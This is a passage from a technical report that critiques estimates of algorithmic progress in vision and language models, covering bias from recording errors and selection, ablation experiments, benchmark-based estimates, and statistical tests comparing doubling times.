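If the fifth model scores 54, the doubling time is 7.2 months. A two-point error in that score would change the doubling time to 3.6 or 18 months.

Real datasets contain many models that depart from the trend, so the problem is less extreme. If the correlation between log compute and year is ρ, the standard error of the compute coefficient is 1/√(1 − ρ²) times what it would be with no correlation. This factor is 2.3 for a correlation of 0.9 and 7.1 for 0.99. A bootstrap captures this loss of precision because its samples include different numbers of the models that depart from the trend.

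It does not account for how collinearity worsens the bias from recording errors. If compute varies less within each year, the same errors make up a larger fraction of the recorded variation. With Confident records, halving the within-year standard deviation to half an order of magnitude lowers r from 0.92 to 0.66, and the estimated doubling time falls from 6.6 to 3.7 months, although the true value is still 8.0.

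Even perfect records would not fully separate the effects of compute growth and new algorithms if some innovations only help at large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that much of the measured trend in algorithmic progress may come from steady growth in compute rather than from steady invention.

### Differences between laboratories

The regressions assume that algorithms are equally good everywhere at a given date. Whitfill objects that this assumption rules out one company having better algorithms than another, or than universities. If algorithm quality differs between laboratories and is correlated with how much compute or data they use, the estimated rate of algorithmic progress is biased.

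Whitfill shows this with a simplified language equation that includes only the amount of text:

ln L = ln B − β × ln D − β_year × t − β × ε

As before, L is the loss, D the amount of text and t the year. The new term, ε, is how far a laboratory's algorithms are ahead of or behind the average for that year. Because ε isn't in the data, the regression's estimate of the effect of D includes part of the effect of ε.

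If laboratories with better algorithms also use more text, D looks more valuable than it is. The estimate of β is then too high, the estimate of β_year is too low, and the rate of progress, β_year/β, comes out too slow. If better laboratories use less text, all three errors reverse and progress looks too fast. Let s be the average change in ε when ln D rises by one within a year, and k the yearly growth of ln D. Whitfill's result then simplifies to:

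estimated rate = g − (g + k) × s / (1 + s)

It holds if s is greater than −1. Random recording error is the special case s = −(1 − r). A model whose compute or data is overstated looks like one with poor algorithms, because it performs worse than expected from its recorded resources.

Whitfill thinks the sign could be positive or negative. The companies with the most data may also have the best engineers. But a company with better algorithms may already lead the market with a modest amount of data and have no reason to use more.

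To see how large the bias might be, he ran 1,000 simulations for each of a range of correlations between ε and ln D. He used the actual dates and dataset sizes from the language study but generated the losses using a true rate of 0.45 a year in natural logarithms.

| Correlation between algorithm quality and amount of text | Estimated rate (a year) | Doubling time of data efficiency (months) |
|---|---|---|
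| 0.5 | 0.165 | 50 |
| No bias (true value) | 0.45 | 18 |
| −0.5 | 0.93 | 9 |

These doubling times are for data efficiency alone, so they are not directly comparable with those for compute. The size of the bias also depends on how much algorithm quality varies between laboratories. Whitfill had to assume a value for this variation, and he warns against taking the exact magnitudes too seriously.

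Whitfill also roughly estimates the actual bias. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues found a β of about 0.37 in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), using experiments that hold the algorithm fixed. The preprint of the language study gives about 0.04. Dividing the same β_year by the larger β would cut the estimated rate of progress to about a ninth. Whitfill calls this very much a first-pass argument, since the studies differ in many other ways.

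His own equations suggest that selection cannot explain the whole ninefold gap. A correction that raises β must also lower β_year, because the average yearly improvement stays the same. If the amount of text grew by more than about 12% a year, as it almost certainly did, raising β from 0.04 to 0.37 would make β_year negative, meaning that algorithms were getting worse. The correction would also require s to be about −0.89, meaning that laboratories using ten times as much text in the same year had algorithms almost eight times less efficient on average.

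The missing constant for unavoidable loss could explain part of the gap instead. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate this constant at 1.82. If an equation without a constant absorbs all of it into the text term, that term falls more slowly as text increases. With their coefficients, the apparent β would be 0.21 at 10^8 tokens, 0.07 at 10^10 and 0.04 at 10^11. This reduces the apparent effects of text and time by the same proportion, so it does not bias the ratio between them. Ho and colleagues doubt this explanation because adding a constant hardly changed their coefficients, but their fitted constant was close to zero, so the result is weak evidence against it.

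In Epoch AI's newsletter, one of the researchers behind the language study calls Whitfill's argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal", but still thinks compute requirements probably fall several-fold a year, partly because different methods give similar results. That agreement is weaker support than it seems, because Whitfill's argument applies to almost any estimate from observational data. Whitfill recommends running experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random, or finding an outside influence that changed laboratories' compute but not their algorithms.

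### Missing models

Selective publication can create a correlation between compute and algorithm quality where none existed. Suppose four laboratories each train a model in the same year, one for each combination of high or low compute and good or poor algorithms. Across the four, compute and quality are unrelated. But the model with low compute and poor algorithms performs badly, so its laboratory doesn't publish it. Of the three published models, the low-compute one has good algorithms, but only one of the two high-compute ones does. The correlation among them is −0.5, which makes progress look too fast.

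Epoch AI notes that models with less compute are less likely to count as notable or to be publicly documented. The way the vision and language studies selected models may add to the problem. Erdil and Besiroglu kept only the best models from each paper, and Ho and colleagues favoured those with the lowest perplexity in their category when a paper presented ten or more. Both choices avoid giving a few papers too much weight, but they also favour small models with unusually good methods.

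Secrecy removes models with both large compute and good algorithms from the published record. If the laboratory with both discloses nothing, the correlation between compute and algorithm quality among the other three laboratories is again −0.5. However, secrecy at the frontier has become more common, so it also removes good algorithms mainly from the later years, which makes progress look slower. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

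### An interval fifty times too narrow

Even with good data, a fitting mistake can produce a misleading interval. The best-documented case is the Chinchilla scaling law, the basis of the language regression. Its developers trained over 400 models to find how a laboratory should divide extra compute between a larger network and more text. One of their three methods fitted an equation for loss and gave an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that describes how fast the network should grow with compute.

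Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 245 of the data points from a published chart by reading each point's position and colour. They left out five outliers and refitted the equation. They estimated the exponent at 0.513 with a standard error of 0.018, which gives an 80% interval about 0.05 wide, roughly 50 times as wide as the original. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of observations, so an interval as narrow as the original would need about 2,500 times as many training runs, or 600,000.

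The interval was very narrow because the original team's code averaged the errors over all models instead of adding them up. This made the numbers so small that the fitting program stopped before reaching the best solution. The same thing happened in every bootstrap draw, so the estimates hardly moved from their starting values. One of the lead authors confirmed this explanation.

The early stop also affected the central estimate. The original equation implied training on about 70 tokens per parameter, while the team's other two methods and the corrected fit supported about 20, which the narrow interval excluded. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) recovered the data again and found an interval about 0.045 wide. The narrow interval reappeared when each bootstrap refit started from the full-dataset solution, a common shortcut.

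The vision and language intervals are wide, so they show no obvious sign of this fault. But they come from similar equations, which are hard to fit, and Whitfill found a bug in the language study's code. Epoch AI's newsletter reports that the bug did not change the numbers much. Recalculated with updated data, the newsletter's 95% interval is 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year, or doubling times of about 2 to 21 months.

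### Errors that vision and language share

An error that affects both domains equally matters less for comparing them than for estimating either domain's rate of progress. The vision and language regressions have two researchers in common, and both assume that algorithms are equally good everywhere and include at most three models per paper. In both domains, compute grew while algorithms improved, and small models that performed poorly were less likely to be published.

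If recording errors and compute growth are the same in both domains, most of the bias cancels when the domains are compared. Suppose the true doubling times are 9.0 months for vision and 8.0 for language, and r is 0.9 in both. The estimated doubling times are then 7.0 and 6.4 months. Both are too short, but the estimated difference in growth rates is only about 11% larger than the true difference.

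If the quality of the records differs between domains, the bias does not cancel when the domains are compared. Suppose the true doubling time is 8.0 months in both, but r is 0.8 for vision and 0.9 for language. The estimates would be 5.1 and 6.4 months, a false difference of almost 0.5 doublings a year. The published central estimates, about 9 and 8 months, differ by less than 0.2 doublings a year. Unequal errors are quite likely, because the vision regression relies on reconstructed compute, while the language regression uses parameter counts and the amount of training text, which papers report more often.

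Selection may also differ between domains. Secrecy about frontier models mainly affects language, and laboratories competing to sell language models may choose their compute differently from academic groups working on ImageNet. If better algorithms tended to be used with more compute in one domain and less in the other, the two estimates of progress would be biased in opposite directions, and the sizes of the biases would add when the estimates are compared.

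## Other estimates for language models: ablation experiments and broad benchmarks

Researchers can train old and new designs side by side to test the language regression's assumption that savings are the same at every scale, which also avoids the selection bias in published models. Other researchers estimate progress from benchmark scores or from the length of the tasks that recent models can complete. The central estimates from these methods, all for language models, range from about a 2-fold to a 20-fold saving a year, or doubling times of roughly 11 to 3 months.

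### Removing innovations one at a time

An ablation experiment removes or replaces one component of a system and measures how much worse the system gets. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports ablations on a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, tiny by current standards. The researchers swapped one modern component at a time for an older alternative and re-trained the model. They compared the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss all versions could reach.

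| Newer component | Older component | Saving from the newer one |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each block of the network | Rescaling them after it | 1.87-fold |
| AdamW, a rule for adjusting parameters | Plain gradient descent | 1.67-fold |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | The original Transformer's encoding | 1.44-fold |
| SwiGLU, a function applied inside each block | GeLU | 1.17-fold |
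| RMSNorm, a simpler way to rescale signals | Layer normalisation | 1.09-fold |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | The original Transformer's schedule | Under 1.05-fold |

No single change halves the compute needed, and the savings do not multiply. Based on the separate results, reverting four kinds of component at once should have increased the compute needed by a factor of 3.55, but it increased it by a factor of only 1.33. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The old engine may run worse there than it did in the Model T, so swapping only the engine could exaggerate how much engines have improved.

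The measured gain was also smaller than the product of the individual savings when they compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the type of recurrent network that Transformers replaced. Multiplying the savings predicts a 21.7-fold gain, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. The measured gains also depend on the method used to estimate them. The researchers used curves fitted across many model sizes, which give 1.33-fold for the four reverted components and 7.9-fold for the LSTM. The individual training runs give 2.7-fold and 5.9-fold, respectively.

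They did not test better training data, better tokenisers (the programs that split text into tokens) or mixture-of-experts designs, in which only part of the network processes each token. Including rough estimates for these from other studies raises the total to about 76-fold. The language regression's 22,000-fold saving is still 290 times larger.

### Gains that grow with scale

To look for the missing factor, the researchers trained three designs at a range of sizes, from 1.6 million to nearly 30 million parameters. One was a modern Transformer, another a Transformer with the older components put back, and the last an LSTM. They subtracted an unavoidable loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to what remained:

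loss above the minimum = A × compute^(−α)

A larger α means the loss falls faster as compute grows. The value of α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for the older one and 0.067 for the LSTM. The two Transformers improve with scale at nearly the same pace, so the compute saved by switching from the older to the modern one hardly depends on size. The LSTM falls further behind as models grow. It needs 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, but 29 times as much to reach 4.4.

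If the old design has fitted exponent a and the new one b, the saving is proportional to C^(b/a − 1), where C is the compute of the new design. Here the exponent b/a − 1 is about 0.39, so each tenfold increase in compute more than doubles the saving.

Another gain that depends on scale came from a better division of compute between parameters and text. The Kaplan scaling law of 2020 recommended spending most extra compute on larger networks, while the Chinchilla law of 2022 recommended increasing parameters and text about equally. By the paper's formula, switching from Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling saves almost nothing at 10^18 operations, 1.2-fold at 10^20, 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10^22 and about 18-fold at 10^24. These figures are uncertain because the formula uses the original Chinchilla constants, which Besiroglu and colleagues later showed to be a poor fit, and because nobody knows which rule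 many developers followed.

At 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the level the researchers use for notable models in 2023, their extrapolated total gain is 3,360-fold. Replacing LSTMs with Transformers contributes 352-fold, Chinchilla scaling 3.7-fold and everything else 2.6-fold. The first two changes, which depend on scale, account for 88% of the doublings.

| Compute | What the total includes | Saving, 2012–2023 | Doubling time (months) |
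|---|---|---|---|
| About 10^15 | Tested changes and mixture of experts | 16-fold | 33 |
| About 10^15 | The same, plus better data and tokenisers | 76-fold | 21 |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | Tested changes, mixture of experts and Chinchilla scaling | 3,360-fold | 11 |

Nearly the same list of innovations over the same eleven years therefore gives a doubling time of 33 or 11 months, depending on model size.

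The researchers conclude that they can account for most of the progress in the language regression, leaving a factor of 6.5 unexplained (22,000 divided by 3,360). This comparison overstates the share they explain, because the 22,000-fold saving accumulated over nine years and the 3,360-fold saving over eleven. At the regression's doubling time of 7.5 months, eleven years would give a saving of about 200,000-fold, which leaves a factor of 60 unexplained. The experiments then account for about two-thirds of the doublings instead of four-fifths. Better data could explain part of the gap, since the extrapolated total doesn't include data improvements.

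### An extrapolation over five orders of magnitude

The fitted exponents have 95% intervals of at most ±0.001. They are this narrow partly because each training run contributes many points to the fit, and neighbouring points on the same learning curve are far from independent. The researchers expect most of the uncertainty to come from other sources, including training settings and the choice of data.

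They tested what happens if the gap between the exponents is 25% larger or smaller. If the loss at 10^16 operations is held at its measured value, the total saving in 2023 ranges from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, which corresponds to doubling times of about 15 to 9 months. Without this constraint, the range widens to between 17-fold and 2.16 million-fold, but most of those curves no longer match the experiments. Neither range is a confidence interval, since the 25% is an arbitrary choice.

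The largest LSTM runs used around 10^17 operations, so the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's newsletter calls this extrapolation heroic and notes that the dependence on scale might change with scale. It quotes a saving of over 20,000-fold at 10^23 operations, apparently from an earlier version of the paper. The current fits would give roughly 7,000-fold at that scale, so revising the experiments seems to have reduced the estimate about threefold.

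The LSTM is the most doubtful part of the comparison. Laboratories have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, while the researchers found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. Better settings might narrow the LSTM's gap with the Transformer. People long thought plain gradient descent was unsuitable for training Transformers, until later work found settings that made it nearly as good as newer methods. The researchers did try two changes to improve the LSTM. Adding a second layer made it worse at every size. They also stopped randomly switching off parts of the network during training, which is a recommended practice, and this lowered the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9.

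### Why a rate needs a baseline and a scale

Suppose a laboratory trains a new mixture-of-experts Transformer every year with steadily more compute, but never changes the design. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates that the compute saving relative to an LSTM would grow by about 63% a year, doubling every 17 months. But the saving relative to an ordinary Transformer would stay at about 2-fold, so the rate of progress measured against that baseline would be zero.

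Both answers are correct. The laboratory invented nothing during those years, and it gained more from an old invention only because its budget grew. A doubling time for algorithmic progress is therefore incomplete without the compute level and the baseline algorithm.

If laboratories stopped increasing their training compute, the part of the measured trend that comes from scale would stop too, even if researchers kept working at the same pace. Developers with small budgets would see much slower progress than the headline rates.

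The newsletter describes this explanation as plausible but incomplete. In the year before it was published, capabilities improved without much growth in training compute, which its author thinks better data explains more easily. He also compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. If efficiency improved 10-fold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient, but the two designs do not look different enough to explain that gap. Cleaner, more targeted and partly artificial training text might explain much of the difference, though he is not sure the numbers add up.

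### Many benchmarks on one scale

The experiments measure loss on ordinary text, which is not quite what most people mean by a capable model. Benchmarks test more useful skills, but each one covers only a short period before models score close to the maximum. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gets around this by combining 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty on a common scale:

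score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

σ is the logistic function from the vision regression. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and the slope describes how quickly scores rise around that point. On this scale, GPT-4's capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65.

The researchers then relate capability to training compute:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

The value of b measures the quality of a model's algorithms and data, and k measures how much extra compute helps. If b rises by Δb a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). To estimate k without confusing compute with better algorithms, they compared models of different sizes within one family, whose developer used the same methods and data throughout. Three families of Meta's Llama models had enough data:

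| Family used for k | k | Δb a year | Yearly saving (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5-fold (2 to 10) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4-fold (1 to 10) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20-fold (7 to 50) |

With the average k of 0.168, the saving is about 6-fold a year, which is a doubling time of 4.6 months. The full range is from 1-fold (no progress) to 50-fold (a doubling time of about 2 months).

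The interval for each family covers only the uncertainty in the trend of b and treats k as known, although each family has just four models. The large differences between families are therefore the only sign of how uncertain k is. The researchers are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it.

They also estimated k and the trend in other ways, and the table shows how much the estimates change. "Most capable" models set a record for capability when they came out, and "most efficient" models set a record for b.

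| Method | k | Yearly saving | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slopes within families, most capable models | 0.168 | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Slopes within families, most efficient models | 0.168 | 9-fold | 3 to 40 |
| One slope across all models, most capable | 0.22 | 2.7-fold | 1.1 to 6.5 |
| One slope across all models, most efficient | 0.22 | 3.5-fold | 2.6 to 4.8 |
| Regression on compute and release date | About 0.12 | 20-fold | 7 to 40 |

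The single slope across all models is almost certainly too high. Later models have both more compute and better algorithms, so the slope attributes some of the gains from better algorithms to compute and understates the rate of algorithmic progress. Adding the release date to the regression corrects this in principle, but compute and date rise together, and random errors in the compute figures bias the estimate in the opposite direction, as they do in the vision regression. The 95% intervals in the last two rows of the table do not overlap (2.6 to 4.8 and 7 to 40), although both estimates draw on the same collection of models.

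### Lines through models of similar capability

The Rosetta Stone paper uses a simpler approach that needs no estimate of k. For each capability band 0.3 units wide, it finds the first model in the band, then fits a line through the later models that reached the same band with record-low compute. This is the fixed-threshold method with a capability band in place of a single score.

The median estimate over ten bands is about 10-fold a year, a doubling time of 3.6 months, and the estimates range from 2-fold to 400-fold. The estimate is 400-fold for the band from 1.2 to 1.5, but only 10-fold for the band from 1.4 to 1.7. This difference is hard to explain except as noise, because the shift of 0.2 units equals only about four months of improvement in the best models. The bands also overlap, so the ten estimates are not independent, and the researchers consider the method quite unreliable.

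Much of the noise comes from the model that starts each line. If its developer used far more compute than necessary, the next model of similar ability will seem to show a large gain in efficiency. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well, and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Repeating that gain every month for a year would give a 5^12-fold, or 244 million-fold, reduction in compute. The two developers probably differed in efficiency all along, so the comparison measures the difference between them rather than a month of progress.

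Epoch AI's newsletter lists another analysis of this kind, with a median of 16-fold a year. The accompanying overall guess was 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold, or doubling times of 12 to 1.6 months. That interval is a personal judgement and was not calculated by resampling the data. Some lines give 30,000-fold a year, which makes the newsletter's author trust the whole approach less.

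Developers increasingly tune their models for well-known benchmarks, which raises scores more than it raises general ability. The Rosetta Stone paper checked for this by comparing benchmarks on which major laboratories report results with benchmarks on which they don't. Capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, but randomly dividing the benchmarks often produced a gap that large. The data therefore offer no clear evidence of a serious bias, though the test could have missed a modest one.

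Reasoning models, which produce long chains of working before they answer, score better for the same training compute partly because they use more compute on each answer. An estimate that counts only training compute misses this increase and so overstates how much compute has been saved.

### The length of tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, where length means the time a skilled person would need. From 2019 to 2025 the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* works out how much of that growth better algorithms must have supplied:

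rate of algorithmic progress = (growth of time horizon) / γ − (growth of training compute)

All rates are in natural logarithms. The number γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. The researchers estimate it at about 0.454.

A doubling every seven months is a growth rate of 1.19 a year in natural logarithms. Dividing by 0.454 gives 2.6, the annual growth in effective compute needed to produce this trend. If training compute grew about fourfold a year, or 1.4, the remaining 1.2 must have come from algorithms. The published estimate, from matched data on time horizons and compute, is 1.265. At that rate, algorithmic efficiency grows 3.5-fold a year and doubles every 6.6 months (95% interval 2.3 to 12.5 months).

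The subtraction makes the result sensitive to γ. With the same rough growth rates, the doubling time would be about 4 months for a γ of 0.35 and 14 months for a γ of 0.60.

The value of γ comes from only two model families, Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The researchers inferred most of the time horizons from scores on other benchmarks. They measured the Llama models directly, but less carefully than METR usually does. The curves also flatten somewhat for the largest models, which the researchers partly corrected by accounting for how all sizes of Llama 3 were trained on the same amount of text.

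The interval reflects resampling of METR's models and the statistical error in γ, but not how much γ would change with other model families. The Rosetta Stone slopes suggest that the change could be large, since k differs by a factor of 1.7 between Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. The researchers urge caution about applying their estimate more widely.

### Catch-up and frontier progress

Studies that fit lines through models of similar capability measure catch-up progress, which is the fall in the compute needed to repeat an existing result. The extrapolated comparison of Transformers with LSTMs is closer to a measure of frontier progress, which is the contribution of better algorithms to the best results that anyone can achieve. Expressing frontier progress as effective compute always requires extrapolation, because nobody trains old designs at the scale needed to match today's best models.

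Catch-up can be faster because followers can learn from the leader. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Epoch AI's newsletter gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT with about 3% of the compute. This counts as a 33-fold saving only because the usual accounting leaves out the compute used to train BERT. Distillation of this kind reduces the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability, but it doesn't help the leading laboratory go beyond that level.

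It is unclear how much distillation affects the published rates. The main Rosetta Stone estimate of 6-fold a year excludes models known to be distilled, and including them lowers it only to about 5-fold. But developers often do not disclose distillation, so the 6-fold estimate probably still includes some distilled models.

Gains that grow with scale have the opposite effect and can make frontier progress faster than catch-up progress. A method that cuts compute 10-fold for a small model and 1,000-fold for a large one helps far more at the frontier than it helps someone reproduce an old result with less compute. A regulator worried about how soon small groups could copy a dangerous model needs the catch-up rate, while someone forecasting what the largest laboratories will build needs the frontier rate.

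### Different quantities or noise?

The main estimates for language, converted to the same units, are:

| Estimate | Yearly saving | Doubling time (months) | Range (months) | What the range is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.1-fold | 11 | 9 to 15 | Exponent gap 25% larger or smaller |
| Published language regression | 3.0-fold | 7.5 | 1.7 to 22.5 | 90% interval over pooled equations |
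| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.5-fold | 6.6 | 2.3 to 12.5 | 95% interval |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main estimate | 6-fold | 4.6 | 2.1 to no progress | Spread across three families |
| The same, capability bands | 10-fold | 3.6 | 1.4 to 12 | Lowest to highest result |
| The same, regression on date | 20-fold | 2.8 | 2.3 to 4.3 | 95% interval |

Part of the spread may be real, because the published regression uses models from 2012 to 2023, while the main Rosetta Stone analysis starts in 2023, and progress may have sped up. The Rosetta Stone paper found that the capability of the best models rose by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards. But its method also reported accelerations in 38% of simulations that contained none, and growth in compute also contributes to the rise in capability.

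The estimates also differ in how much they include of post-training, the further training that turns a text-predicting model into an assistant or a reasoning model. The regression leaves it out, while benchmark scores reflect some of its benefits. The newsletter cites an estimate that early reasoning models brought a roughly 10-fold gain on mathematics and science benchmarks. Spread over two years, a single gain of that size would raise a rate of 3-fold a year to about 9.5-fold. The rate would then drop back unless another such gain followed.

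But noise alone could produce most of the spread. In the Rosetta Stone analysis, changing the family used for k moves the estimate from 4-fold to 20-fold, which covers most of the range in the table, even though the period, the models and the definition of capability stay the same. Because estimates within one study can vary this much, the gap between the regression's 3-fold estimate and the main benchmark estimate of 6-fold is not good evidence that benchmark performance improves faster than loss on text.

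The task-length estimate closely matches the language regression, but its interval also includes the main Rosetta Stone estimate and the median of the capability bands. The estimate also depends on Llama 3.1, the family that gave the outlying result in the Rosetta Stone analysis, so anything unusual about that family would affect both studies.

Epoch AI's newsletter reviews most of these results and gives a best guess of 10-fold a year. Its author, who worked on both the regression and the Rosetta Stone paper, gives an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold, or doubling times of 12 to 2 months. His guess covers all training, including post-training, and he says it might change from day to day. As a check, he compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a much later OpenAI model that used about the same training compute and scored substantially higher on a broad test of knowledge. He estimates 2-fold to 5-fold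 a year from this pair, which is slower than his best guess.

A more recent synthesis, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools four estimates into an efficiency growth rate of 0.92 a year in natural logarithms, which is a doubling time of 9 months (range about 4 to 20). It gives priority to the falling price of running models, which is a different measure from training compute. The paper uses this rate to simulate whether AI research could keep accelerating without more hardware or staff. Research keeps accelerating in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency rates and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

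## Whether doubling times differ between domains

The regressions give a doubling time of about 9 months for vision and 8.4 or 6.1 months for language, depending on the version of the language study. The intervals overlap heavily: 3.55 to 25.40 months for vision, against 4.5 to 14.3 for language in the preprint and 2.4 to 14.8 in the published version. This overlap doesn't show that the two domains improve at the same speed.

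### Why overlapping intervals are not a test

Suppose one domain has an estimated doubling time of 6 months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 9, and another has an estimate of 12 months, with an interval of 8 to 18. The intervals overlap between 8 and 9 months. But if both domains had a true doubling time of 8.5 months, the first estimate would be much too low and the second much too high. Independent errors are rarely that large in opposite directions, so a gap this wide would occur only about 2% of the time if the true doubling times were equal.

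Two independent estimates differ significantly if their 95% intervals don't overlap, but they can also differ significantly when the intervals overlap. If each estimate has a standard error of s, their difference has a standard error of √2 × s, so a difference of 2.77 × s is significant at the 5% level. The intervals overlap until the estimates are 3.92 × s apart.

Another shortcut is to check whether one study's central estimate lies inside another study's interval. Ho and colleagues do this when they note that their estimate of 7.5 months falls within the ranges for vision and reinforcement learning. This check leaves out the uncertainty in the 7.5-month estimate. It is also easy to pass when the other interval is wide, and any doubling time from about 4 to 25 months would fall within the vision interval.

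### A test on the log scale

A proper test divides the difference between two estimates by the standard error of that difference. For doubling times, it works best on logarithms. In months, the vision interval extends three times as far above the estimate as below it. On a log scale it is nearly symmetric, because the upper limit is 2.8 times the estimate and the estimate is 2.5 times the lower limit. Using logarithms also gives the same result for doubling times and growth rates, because one is proportional to the reciprocal of the other.

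A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so its full width is 3.92 standard errors:

standard error = (ln upper − ln lower) / 3.92

The standard error of the log doubling time is (3.235 − 1.267)/3.92 = 0.50 for vision and (2.660 − 1.504)/3.92 = 0.29 for the language preprint. The two log doubling times differ by ln 8.95 − ln 8.4 = 0.06, and the standard error of that difference is √(0.50² + 0.29²) = 0.58. The z-score is therefore 0.06/0.58, or about 0.1, well below the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level in a two-sided test.

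| Language estimate (months) | Vision doubling time divided by language | z | Chance of a gap this wide if the rates are equal | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint, preferred equation: 8.4 (4.5 to 14.3) | 1.07 | 0.1 | 91% | 0.3 to 3.3 |
| Published, preferred equation: 6.1 (2.4 to 14.8) | 1.5 | 0.6 | 57% | 0.4 to 5.6 |
| Published, pooled equations: 7.5 (0.9 to 24.6) | 1.2 | 0.2 | 86% | 0.2 to 8.2 |

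None of the differences is close to statistically significant. The last column is more informative than the z-scores. Under the published preferred equation, the doubling time for vision could be less than half or more than five times the doubling time for language. The intervals in the third row are not directly comparable, because the pooled interval includes uncertainty about the equation and the vision interval does not.

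### How far the assumptions matter

The test assumes that the errors are independent and roughly log-normal (their logarithms follow a bell curve). Erdil and Besiroglu found skewed bootstrap distributions with more than one peak, so log-normality is only an approximation for vision. It is also imperfect for language, where the published 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3 months implies a standard error of 0.37 but the 95% interval implies 0.46. If the errors were log-normal, the two standard errors would agree, apart from noise from using only 100 bootstrap draws. Using 0.37 only slightly changes the interval for the ratio, which becomes 0.4 to 5.0.

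Skew also affects the central estimates, because the 8.95-month doubling time for vision is a mean of bootstrap draws, while the language figures are medians. The vision coefficients directly give 8.06 months. Using that figure lowers the ratio of the vision doubling time to the published language estimate from 1.5 to 1.3. The ratio to the preprint's language estimate falls to 0.96, which would make progress very slightly faster in vision than in language.

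Comparing growth rates avoids the log-normal assumption by using each interval's unequal upper and lower widths. On the published figures, language gains 0.6 more doublings a year than vision, with an approximate 95% interval from 1.7 fewer to 3.8 more. A better method would pair the two studies' bootstrap draws at random and compute the ratio for each pair. Anyone could do this with the code both teams released.

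Independence is a reasonable assumption for sampling error, because the two datasets contain different models. Shared methods are more complicated. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the standard error of the difference becomes:

√(s₁² + s₂² − 2 × ρ × s₁ × s₂)

A positive correlation between the two estimates makes the comparison more precise, because errors that push both the same way partly cancel. With a correlation of 0.5, z for the published estimate rises from 0.6 to 0.8. The difference would be significant only with a correlation above about 0.92. Errors that affect one domain more than the other, such as poorer compute records for vision, do not cancel, and neither published interval includes them.

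### What the test could have detected

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size. For 80% power, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors, which is the 1.96 needed for significance plus 0.84 so that 80% of estimates exceed that threshold. On the log scale, that is 1.6 with the preprint's interval and 1.9 with the published one, or doubling times that differ by factors of 5.1 and 6.8. If algorithms for language doubled effective compute every 6 months, algorithms for vision would have to take roughly 31 to 41 months for a comparison of these two studies to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

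| True ratio of doubling times | Power with the preprint's interval | Power with the published interval | Data needed for 80% power (published interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 11% | 9% | 22 times as much |
| 2 | 22% | 17% | 8 times |
| 3 | 47% | 36% | 3 times |
| 5 | 79% | 65% | 1.4 times |
| 7 | 92% | 81% | About the present amount |

The estimates in the last column assume that standard errors shrink with the square root of the amount of independent data. Detecting a ratio of 1.5 would then take about 2,700 image classifiers and 5,100 language models. The real requirement would be higher because models from the same paper are correlated.

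The table shows that a non-significant result is very weak evidence that the rates are equal. The test comes out non-significant 95% of the time if they are equal, and 91% of the time if one domain's doubling time is 1.5 times the other's.

### Testing for equality

In an equivalence test, the null hypothesis is that the rates differ by more than some margin, rather than that they are equal. The test checks whether the data rule out a difference that large.

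The margin has to be based on how the estimate will be used, not on the data. Over five years, a doubling time of 8 months gives a 180-fold saving in compute, while 12 months gives a 32-fold saving. A forecaster who borrows a rate from another domain would probably want the two domains' doubling times to differ by no more than this factor of 1.5.

With a margin of 1.5, the test has two parts. One asks whether the data reject a ratio of 1.5 or more, and the other whether they reject a ratio of 1/1.5 = 0.67 or less. If both rejections succeed at the 5% level, the rates are equivalent within the margin. This is the same as checking whether the 90% interval for the ratio lies entirely between 0.67 and 1.5. (The level is 90% because each part uses 5% at one end.)

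The 90% interval is 0.4 to 2.8 with the preprint and 0.5 to 4.5 with the published estimate, so both comparisons fail the equivalence test. The published comparison's interval is too wide to fit between the margins, so it would have failed whatever the central estimates were. Even if the estimates for vision and language had been identical, it could have shown equivalence only to within a factor of about 3.1. To have an 80% chance of showing equivalence to within a factor of 1.5 when the true rates are equal, researchers would need about 24 times as much data.

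The two studies therefore can't show that vision and language differ, nor that they are practically the same.

### Why reinforcement learning cannot enter the test

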